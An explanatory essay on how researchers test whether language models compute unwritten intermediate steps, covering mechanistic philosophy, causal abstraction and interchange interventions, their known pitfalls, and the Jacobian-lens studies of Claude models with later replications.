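*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. At a synapse, for example, one neuron releases molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors, which changes the voltage of the next neuron. If a mechanism has the stages A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity such as binding, and an explanation that doesn't identify that activity is incomplete. Finding a "spider" state between a question and its answer identifies B, but not the activities that connect it to the question and the answer.

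In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour. The part belongs if changing it changes what the whole system does, and changing what the whole system does changes the part. The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. To test whether a certain touch neuron is involved, an experimenter can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, or tap the worm and see whether the neuron fires.

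Critics found the second half of the test incoherent. To learn how one thing affects another, an experimenter must change the first without directly changing the second. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing away, so nobody can change the whole behaviour without also changing some of its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* by describing the behaviour as a process with an input, the tap, and an output, the backward movement. Their revised test uses three experiments that together check whether a part lies causally between the input and the output, and it requires the experiments to match. Each experiment has a counterpart in a language model.

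| Test | In the worm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Block the part | Disable the neuron, tap the head and see whether the worm still backs away | Suppress "spider", ask about the animal that spins webs and see whether "8" becomes less likely |
| Activate the part | Stimulate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm backs away | Insert "spider" into a question about another animal and see whether the answer becomes 8 |
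| Start the process | Tap the head and record the neuron while the worm backs away | Ask about the animal that spins webs and check that "spider" is active when the model answers 8 |
| Match the activity | The stimulation must resemble the firing that a tap causes | The inserted activity must resemble what the question itself produces |

Craver and his co-authors explain the matching requirement with a case that violates it. Brushing a worm's head makes a particular neuron fire faster, and overstimulating that neuron can kill it, but brushing the head never does. The two causal links don't form a chain, because they involve different firing rates. The same problem arises when researchers add far more of a feature than any text would produce, as Ma and colleagues did with supposed reasoning features.

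Passing every test is enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but some parts that belong will fail some of them. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of blood plasma alone, so removing one may have no effect, although both belong to the mechanism. A network can also have redundant routes to an answer, so the model may have been using "spider" even if suppressing it leaves the answer at 8.

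Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test finds only ordinary causes between an input and an output, whereas Craver originally wanted to capture a special, non-causal relation between a whole and its parts. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes a similar objection. This objection may be right about the philosophical theory, but it matters little for whether a model used a step, since a step lies causally between a question and its answer. Baumgartner and Casini also object that the revised test cannot show that a part does *not* belong. This matters more here, because it makes the test better at establishing that a model used a step than that it didn't.

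### Moving a step from one problem to another

These tests can show that a state is on the path to an answer without showing what it contributes. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network solves problems of the form (a + b) × c by adding first and then multiplying. If blocking a state led to a wrong answer, that would be consistent with this idea, but also with many others. The researcher needs an experiment whose result depends specifically on the sum.

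The theory of causal abstraction describes such experiments. It starts with two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules that determine their values. One is the proposed algorithm, which has a variable S = a + b and an output S × c. The other is the network, whose variables are its many internal numbers. The researcher proposes a mapping, τ, that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second mapping, ω, that pairs edits to the network with edits to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the central requirement as

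τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is any edit under consideration. In words, editing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the matching edit to the algorithm and running that.

The usual edit is an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it as running a model on a "base" input while setting some variables to the values they would have had on a different "source" input. Many researchers call this activation patching. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, a researcher records a component's activity while a model completes "The capital of France is", then inserts it while the model completes "The capital of Germany is". If the answer shifts towards Paris, the component carries information that affects the answer.

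For the arithmetic network, let the base problem be (4 + 17) × 2 = 42 and the source problem (3 + 5) × 10 = 80. The researcher runs the source problem and records the state that supposedly holds the sum, 8. While the network works on the base problem, the researcher replaces the state that supposedly holds 21 with the recorded one. If the network adds first and this state holds the sum, the network should now answer 8 × 2 = 16, which is the answer to neither problem. Other hypotheses about the state predict other answers.

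| What the moved state holds | Calculation after the move | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | (4 + 17) × 2 | 42 |
| The first number | (3 + 17) × 2 | 40 |
| The second number | (4 + 5) × 2 | 18 |
| The sum | 8 × 2 | 16 |
| The multiplier | 21 × 10 | 210 |
| The finished answer | 80 | 80 |

An answer of 16 is therefore much better evidence than a mere change from 42. The two problems also need to have different sums. If the source were (10 + 11) × 5, both sums would be 21, and moving the sum would leave the answer at 42, just as moving an irrelevant state would.

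One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the experiment on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines it as the proportion of matched interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. For N pairs of a base b and a source s, that is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[network(b ← s) = algorithm(b ← s)],

where b ← s means running b with the step taken from s, and each term counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

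This measure can reveal differences between networks whose ordinary outputs are identical. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the right output for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. Each combination can serve as base or source, which makes 16 ordered pairs, and the algorithm has two internal variables to move, so there are 32 possible interventions. The network agreed with the algorithm on 26 of them, an accuracy of 81.25%. Further training to agree with the algorithm under intervention raised this to 100%, so that the algorithm fully described the network, and left the network's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

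Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation's intermediate states to match the model's at each layer, a standard much like Pylyshyn's strong equivalence. Interchange accuracy falls short of this standard because it edits intermediate states but scores only the final output. Two different processes that give the same outputs after the edits therefore get the same score.

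### Mappings that do the work themselves

A researcher has to locate the sum before moving it, and networks tend to spread a quantity over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, a method that learns the location. It rotates a layer's list of numbers into new coordinates, swaps a few of those coordinates between problems, and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

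Geiger and his co-authors describe a case where this approach worked. A network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons, but they found both comparisons after a rotation.

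However, the procedure adjusts the mapping until the experiment works, so a powerful enough mapping may produce the agreement by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible function may serve as the mapping, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that each layer preserves all the information in the input and has some state that leads to each possible output, that the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

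The arithmetic example illustrates why the theorem holds. If a layer still contains 4, 17 and 2, an unrestricted mapping can read the numbers, add 4 and 17, and put the result in a coordinate labelled "sum". When the researcher replaces 21 with 8 in that coordinate, the mapping can convert the change into whatever internal state makes the network print 16. The network would then seem to use a sum that only the mapping had computed. Nonlinear probes raised a similar worry in the Othello research, but this kind of mapping also writes to the network, so it can produce false evidence that the network uses a value as well as false evidence that the value is present.

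The theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether one could be learned. They used short stories in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a flexible mapping, they got 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only started to get the task right after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear mappings, which researchers normally use, followed the model's own performance more closely.

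A perfect score is therefore compatible with a model that has learned nothing. But the flexible mappings had low accuracy when the stories used for testing had different names from the stories used for fitting. The mappings had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find their order in the model. In the task with pairs of objects, accuracy for one of the algorithms stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, even with a flexible mapping, so a mapping that exists in principle may be hard to find.

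### Does everything compute everything?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar problem. They argued that on simple accounts of computation, almost any physical object would count as carrying out almost any computation. If a mapping from physical states to computational ones were enough, a rock warming in the sun would count as calculating (4 + 17) × 2, because someone could label its successive states "4 + 17", "21 × 2" and "42".

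David Chalmers replied that an object carries out a computation only if it has parts corresponding to the computation's parts, with the right causal relations between them. The rock fails this test because changing the state labelled "21" to one labelled "8" would not make the next state 16. An interchange intervention imposes the same kind of requirement. Sutter's theorem shows that networks can meet this requirement for any algorithm, so Chalmers's reply no longer seems to be enough.

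Geiger and his co-authors accept the theorem and keep their definition. On their view, a network can easily carry out an algorithm in this minimal sense, and even a contrived mapping gives someone real control over the network, at least in principle, though it doesn't provide a good explanation.

They illustrate the difference with two circuits for judging pairs. Let m be the result of comparing the first pair and n the result of comparing the second, with 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so the answer is m × n. The first circuit computes m, computes n and multiplies them. The second computes m and, separately, computes the answer from all four objects in a single step, so it never compares the second pair on its own. But multiplying the two quantities it does compute recovers that comparison, because m × (m × n) = n. After this recoding, the second circuit looks just like the first,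 including a comparison it never made. To change that supposed comparison, an experimenter would have to rewire parts of the circuit, not just change a single value.

According to Geiger and his co-authors, there is no reason to trust the recoded description beyond the cases already studied. People who explain a system usually want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, she should also be able to judge pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. Geiger and his co-authors cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables that researchers had located with linear mappings helped to predict how models would handle new versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price falls within a range might give the price in Turkish lira.

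This defence is convincing as advice about what to test, and it correctly picks out the contrived mappings in Sutter's experiments, which failed on new names. But the same flexible mappings worked on new stories that reused the old names, so whether a mapping passes depends on how different the new cases have to be, which the defence leaves open. Allowing only linear mappings makes success more impressive but risks missing a step that a network stores in a nonlinear form. Csordás and colleagues found nonlinear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, though Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores one of its causal variables that way.

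### Simple mappings can mislead too

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion," in which an intervention produces the predicted change by activating a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

An intervention can produce the predicted output even when it targets a quantity the network does not normally use. Suppose a network takes a number x as input and stores it twice, as p and as r, while a third quantity, q, stays at zero. Its output is r + 2q, which equals x because q is zero, and p has no effect on it. A researcher looking for where the network stores x tries the combination p + q, which also equals x for every input. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The intervention raises p + q from 1 to its source value of 5 and leaves p − q at 1, so p becomes 3 and q becomes 2. Since r is still 1, the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as predicted.

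The experiment would succeed for every pair of inputs, although the network normally uses only r. The supposed step fails Craver's blocking test, because setting p and q to zero changes nothing. The intervention also fails his matching requirement, because q = 2 never occurs in an ordinary run. Wu and colleagues disputed the illusion argument in a 2024 reply, but the arithmetic shows that a perfect score with a simple mapping isn't enough to establish that a state is a step.

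Many algorithms can also align with the same network, a result that Sutter and colleagues credit to Méloux and colleagues (2025). If a network adds three numbers in a single operation, one researcher might believe that it adds the first two and then the third, while another believes that it starts with the last two. With 4, 17 and 2 as the base and 3, 5 and 10 as the source, the first researcher moves the sum of the first two numbers from the source to the base and correctly predicts 8 + 2 = 10. The second moves the sum of the last two and correctly predicts 4 + 15 = 19. Both accounts would score 100%, although they are incompatible and the network computes neither sum.

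Looking at the complete state after the edit would help. To make the first two numbers add up to 8 without changing their difference, the researcher has to turn 4 and 17 into −2.5 and 10.5, values that a network reading only whole numbers never stores. The researcher could also repeat the experiment when the network has read the numbers but not yet done anything with them. If the edit works there too, the researcher hasn't located a sum that the network computed. Testing on new numbers would not help, because both predictions are right for all numbers.

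### What each kind of study supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches claims to evidence using a "ladder" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns association, or whether two things occur together. The middle rung concerns intervention, or whether changing one thing changes another. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

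Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests, which people sometimes get around with prompts called jailbreaks. The table applies their distinctions to five kinds of study.

| Study | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activity | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
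| A written label predicts when a feature is active | The label separates passages that activate the feature from those that don't | What the feature causes |
| Adding a direction to the activity makes refusals more common | The direction gives researchers a way to control refusal | Whether the model itself uses that direction to decide |
| Removing or patching a circuit changes how often the model refuses | The circuit affects refusal, on average, for the prompts tested | Whether it is necessary, is the only such circuit, or works on new jailbreaks |
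| Changing the activity on one jailbroken prompt makes the model refuse | That change would have led to refusal in that run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The researchers judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and they note that these words may just be customary in the field. The count is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

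The top rung matters for reasoning because "the model used 'spider' to answer this question" is a claim about a particular run. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single forward pass, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one state changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

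Rerunning the prompt doesn't settle what else should stay fixed. Suppose the researcher suppresses "spider" and the model still answers 8 because a backup route becomes more active in response. This shows that the "spider" state was not necessary for the answer. If the researcher suppresses "spider" again but holds the backup at its original level, and the answer changes, then the model relied on that state in the original run. Both results are correct, but only the second is about how the model got its original answer.

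### Controls for a convincing study

Suppose researchers want to show that a language model adds before it multiplies. Before making any edits, they should write down the answers that their explanation and its rivals predict, and choose problems for which those answers differ. Predicting an improvement is especially useful, because random damage seldom makes a model better. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment of this type by Ravfogel and colleagues, who edited a model's internal marking of whether a word belongs to a relative clause. If the model used the marking to make verbs agree with their subjects, pushing it one way should cause more errors and pushing it the other way fewer.

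The researchers should then fit their mapping on some problems and test it on others that differ in ways that shouldn't matter. If they fitted it on bare equations, they could test it on questions about apples and pears. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which edits to a model stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt.

Several comparisons would show whether the result comes from the mapping rather than the model. The researchers could fit the same kind of mapping to a copy of the model with random weights, where a high score would mean that the mapping was doing the arithmetic. They could move a state of similar size that is unrelated to the sum, which should leave the answer at 42. In a language model, they could also try the swap in early layers, where no single token position should hold the sum because attention has not yet brought the numbers together.

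Next, they should check that the edited state as a whole looks like states that occur in ordinary runs, and that later layers change as the algorithm predicts, with signs of 16 replacing signs of 42. Removing the sum should make the model worse at these problems without affecting its knowledge of capital cities. If removal has no effect, the researchers should look for a second route to the answer before concluding that the model doesn't use the sum.

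Finally, researchers should report which interventions failed as well as how many. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the model adds first but occasionally makes mistakes, or that it adds first only when the sum is below 100. Geiger and his co-authors observe that someone can always get a perfect fit by writing the exceptions into the algorithm. The simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, and it allows researchers to describe a failure as the model getting the sum wrong. That description is justified if the simpler algorithm predicts the next set of problems better than the one with exceptions.

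## Do models take intermediate steps that they do not write down?

A language model often has to answer a two-hop question in a single forward pass, without first writing the intermediate step. In 2024, several groups looked for that step inside the models. Yang and colleagues gave models sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found substantial evidence that the models identified the singer, Stevie Wonder, but weaker evidence that they then used him to find his mother. Biran and colleagues found that models sometimes failed because they identified the intermediate entity too late, after the layers that could have looked up the next fact. Copying the state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected many of these answers. Li and colleagues read the intermediate entity out of the middle layers and changed the answer by editing the model along the directions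 they had read.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", and replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This was only one question, and the graph also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed the Texas features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, tests many more questions and controls for several ways a successful swap could mislead.

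### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds internal directions that make a model more likely to say particular words, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. This one records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when someone slightly increases each number in the residual stream at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over many texts:

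J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ, t</sub>

Here h<sub>ℓ, t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The average covers 1,000 passages of ordinary text, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an internal state h, the researchers apply the averaged table and then the model's own output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> · norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h))

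In this formula, norm rescales the list of numbers, W<sub>U</sub> is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank the tokens. Each token has a direction at layer ℓ, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of W<sub>U</sub>J<sub>ℓ</sub>.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text would mix what a state generally represents with how the model uses it in that text. Strengthening "spider" should make "8" more likely in a question about legs, but it might make "spray" more likely in an article on pest control. Across many texts, the most consistent effect is that the model becomes more likely to output "spider" at some point, so that effect remains in the average.

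Two older methods also turn internal states into words. The logit lens applies W<sub>U</sub> directly, as if every layer used the same code as the last one, and it produces mostly fragments in the earlier layers. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, which makes it poor at finding steps along the way. On a question whose unstated step was Mars and whose answer was red, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". (The researchers number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

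Only about 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position. The J-space is the set of states made by adding together positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Its contents make sense only from about layer 38 to layer 92. After that, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token.

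To swap one concept for another, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V<sup>+</sup>h and h<sub>new</sub> = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Multiplying the state by V<sup>+</sup>, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in the state, and σ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the "spider" vector is (1, 0, 0) and the "ant" vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so they overlap. The state (5.6, 0.8, 3) contains 5 units of "spider", 1 of "ant" and 3 of something unrelated. After the swap, the state is (4, 4, 3), with 1 unit of "spider", 5 of "ant" and the same 3 units of the unrelated part.

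This procedure avoids a problem that Sutter and colleagues found with flexible mappings, which can learn to solve a task that the model itself can't do. Gurnee and colleagues compute the J-lens from general text and never adjust it to make a swap succeed, so it can't learn the answers.

### Swapping a step

The main test used 50 two-hop questions whose unstated step was a single token. For each question, the researchers chose a random replacement from the same category and made the swap at every token position. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened on 54% of the questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

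Randomly damaging a model's internal state would hardly ever make it answer with the number of legs on an ant. So on most of these questions, the larger models met the first two of the graded conditions for reasoning. An internal state represented the intermediate step, and changing that state changed the answer in the way expected from its content. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model might have reached the answer another way, or its representation of the concept might not have matched the vector for any single token.

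A swap could succeed only because the "spider" vector contains a little of the "8" vector, so that replacing "spider" with "ant" also adds some "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the step with swapping the answer directly, at different ranges of layers. If swapping the step worked only by changing this hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the step took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median. The comparison covers successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, so it only helps explain how swaps work when they succeed.

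Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses a subtler rival explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might link champagne to a general "Frenchness", separately detect that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together to get Paris. Replacing the Frenchness would then change the answer even though the model never went from France to Paris. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because France and Paris would share the same Frenchness, so swapping either should be about equally effective. In the layers where the model seems to use the intermediate step, swapping that step was much more effective than swapping the answer.

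The model might also keep the concept in places other than the J-lens directions. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unstated step without using the J-lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that hinted at the same thing, such as China, but used different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average for all the steps. They split each probe into a part inside the J-space, which typically explained 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, and the much larger remainder.

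| What the researchers swapped, over 90 questions | Answers that changed to fit the replacement |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the step's J-space contents held at their original values | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space therefore accounted for most of the effect. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder mostly acts by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But a J-space held at its original values still contains the original step, such as "China", which pushes the model towards the original answer. So the 6% shows that the J-space usually outweighs the remainder when the two conflict. It doesn't quite show that the remainder has no influence of its own.

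A J-lens vector seems to do more than make the model say a word, although researchers find the vector through that effect. They gave the model a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Then they asked it to name either the country in the sentence or a country that the sentence was not about. Removing the "France" vector from layers 38 to 54 had almost no effect when the model had to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake when it had to name another country. If the vector only made the model more likely to say "France", removing it should have made that mistake less common, as it did when the researchers removed the vector from the late layers. In the earlier layers, the model seems to use the vector to identify which country to rule out.

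The unstated step can be in a different language from the prompt. When a prompt in Chinese asks for the opposite of "small", the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" before the Chinese answer. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This is weaker evidence than the spider case. Nanda expects an English word and its Chinese translation to have similar directions, so the swap might change the answer directly.

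### One state for many questions

Evans and Davies would ask whether one state feeds several answers or each answer has its own route. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with sentences that each required a different fact about the same thing, such as France's capital, language or continent. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for each sentence, and the answers changed to those for China.

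The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions in each and twelve ways of replacing one item with another. Of the 192 trials, 76 succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Success varied widely by category. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, so at least half of the twelve country replacements must have worked for all four questions. Month swaps worked some of the time, animal swaps rarely, and number-word swaps never. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the original answer, often with the predicted answer further down its list.

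The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the original concept's vector was present beforehand. The researchers see two possible explanations for the results with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't line up with the vectors for number tokens.

The swap result shows that the processes for finding capitals, languages and continents all read the country in the same form, which a table of separate answers would not contain. Anthropic's summary for the public also argues that the swap could not have changed more than one answer if Claude had stored France separately for each type of question. This slightly overstates the result, because the swap acts at every token position and would change several copies at once if they all used the same direction.

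"France" was in the prompt in this test, so it wasn't an unwritten step. In a second experiment, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. They replaced the J-lens vector for the language while the model read the question. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer about the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Over eight passages, the answers to questions like these changed to match the new language almost every time.

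This is the best evidence for the third graded condition, that one step should serve several operations. The model had to infer the language from the text, and one change to that unstated result produced a whole set of matching answers. But the evidence covers only a few kinds of concept, and the results for animals and numbers are a reason not to assume that other kinds work the same way.

The same passages also show where the J-space has no influence. When the model had to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish after the swap. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all these tasks, but only some of the tasks depended on it. A researcher who found "Spanish" in the readout and concluded that the model was using it to write Spanish would have been wrong.

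In a related experiment, line width appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked the model about it. The passages had lines of roughly equal width, and the model had to keep track of that width to break its own lines in the right place. While it wrote, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the model answered 46. Replacing every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines.

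The researchers also asked for the first letter of the number. The model answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it, which is correct for numbers in the forties and sixties. The count is clearly an unwritten step here, because the model had to work it out and then use it to find the letter, without writing the number.

### The order of steps in a sum

Researchers can check the order of unwritten steps by giving a model a problem that has two of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. At the last token of the problem, the first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the J-lens readout at around layer 71. The second, 42, reached the top about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers.

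The researchers confirmed these depths without the J-lens. They averaged the model's activity over many problems where the first sum was 21 and over others where it was some other number, then added the difference between the two averages to one layer at a time. This changed the answer at around layer 71 but had no effect at earlier or later layers. Changing 42 worked at around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda finds this agreement between two methods especially convincing because it rules out many of the ways the J-lens alone could mislead.

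The order of the steps doesn't show how each one leads to the next. To find out how, the researchers turned to Sonnet 4.5 and made different swaps in the same problem.

| Swap | Calculation if the model uses the swapped value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "Doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
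| 7 becomes another number | 42 + the new number | The predicted answer becomes more likely, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 becomes another number | The new first sum × 2 + 7 | Almost no change |

The first two rows are the most informative because the researchers put the same number, 63, into the model in both cases. When 63 replaced the first sum, the model doubled it and added 7 to get 133, but when 63 replaced the product, the model only added 7 to get 70. If 63 only made related numbers more likely, that would not explain why the answers differed in this way.

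The third row shows that the J-space can also hold an operation. The number 2 never appeared separately in the readout. The model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into "doubled" and then applied that to 21. The first addition left no such trace. Its result, 21, appeared already worked out, and swapping the parts of the sum had no effect. The model may compute a sum like 4 + 17 outside the J-space, using the kind of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described, so that only the result enters the J-space.

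All this evidence comes from one problem. The attribution graph that suggested the swaps is also far from complete, since most of the influence on the answer came from activity that lies outside the J-space and that the method doesn't label.

### What happens without the J-space

The swaps change one concept at a time. To see how much depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any token that was among the model's ten most likely outputs in an ordinary run, so that the removal wouldn't just stop the model from saying its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the 50 two-hop questions fell from near the maximum to almost zero. On ordinary text, the removal changed the model's predictions much less.

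Sonnet 4.5's results varied across fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before at judging whether a review was positive, finding an answer in a passage, judging grammar and answering multiple-choice questions. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at two-hop questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing, but the results don't fit that division neatly. Performance fell on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, although many trivia questions need only one fact. Multiple-choice questions also test knowledge, and they were unaffected. Removing the J-space may therefore partly impair a model's ability to produce words that aren't already in the text, whether or not finding them takes reasoning. The researchers also suggest that "automatic"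 could be defined, for language models, as not depending on the J-space. That would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, sometimes asking for the answer straight away and sometimes letting it write out its working first. Removing the J-space harmed its performance much less when it wrote out its working, probably because it could read its earlier results back from the text. The same model may therefore solve the same problem with its intermediate results either in its written working or in its internal activity. So when a model has written down its steps, their absence from the J-space is only weak evidence that it did not reason.

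### Replications and refinements

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available Chinese model. They computed the J-lens from 25 short texts instead of 1,000. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, but the details are less encouraging on whether models take unwritten steps.

The J-lens did well on prompts that required an unstated word in another language and on those with a misspelled word. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate step changed the answer, but swapping the answer directly always worked better, as the "Frenchness" explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that have closely related directions. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed altogether, which Nanda says could be because the team made mistakes or Qwen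 is a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but the most impressive results about several steps in sequence still come from Anthropic's own models.

*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clearer failure on a much older and smaller model. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all eleven layers tested, and placed it 11,184th in the first of them. Computing the lens from 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Poor prediction of the answer isn't a strong objection by itself, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token through most of the model's layers. They consider this an advantage in a tool for finding earlier steps. But the post also reports that the J-lens lost on a task where the theory behind it predicts it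 should win. GPT-2 may have no J-space worth finding, since Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and don't know whether small ones have the same structure.

The J-lens has other limits that its inventors acknowledge. It can name only concepts that are single tokens, and some readouts make no sense to anyone. It gives an unordered list, so it may show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected. Nanda adds that noise in the vectors does more harm when researchers edit a model than when they only read it, because an edit also puts that noise into the model. He considers the J-lens good for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less reliable for confirming them.

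Gurnee and colleagues describe a "template lens" that eases some of these limits. It finds a direction for any chosen word by averaging the model's activity at the end of passages where that word would come next. The researchers used it to replace Tchaikovsky, whose name takes several tokens, with Beethoven in the model's activity. The model then answered "German" instead of "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Across 112 such swaps, the J-lens did much worse on longer names, while the template lens did not. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does.

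Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more direct improvement, the J++ lens. Some token positions contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. The J++ lens sorts the model's activity at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. The learned weights mostly serve to ignore the bad Jacobians. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. They present this as an early result, and finding the steps more reliably doesn't by itself show that the model uses them.

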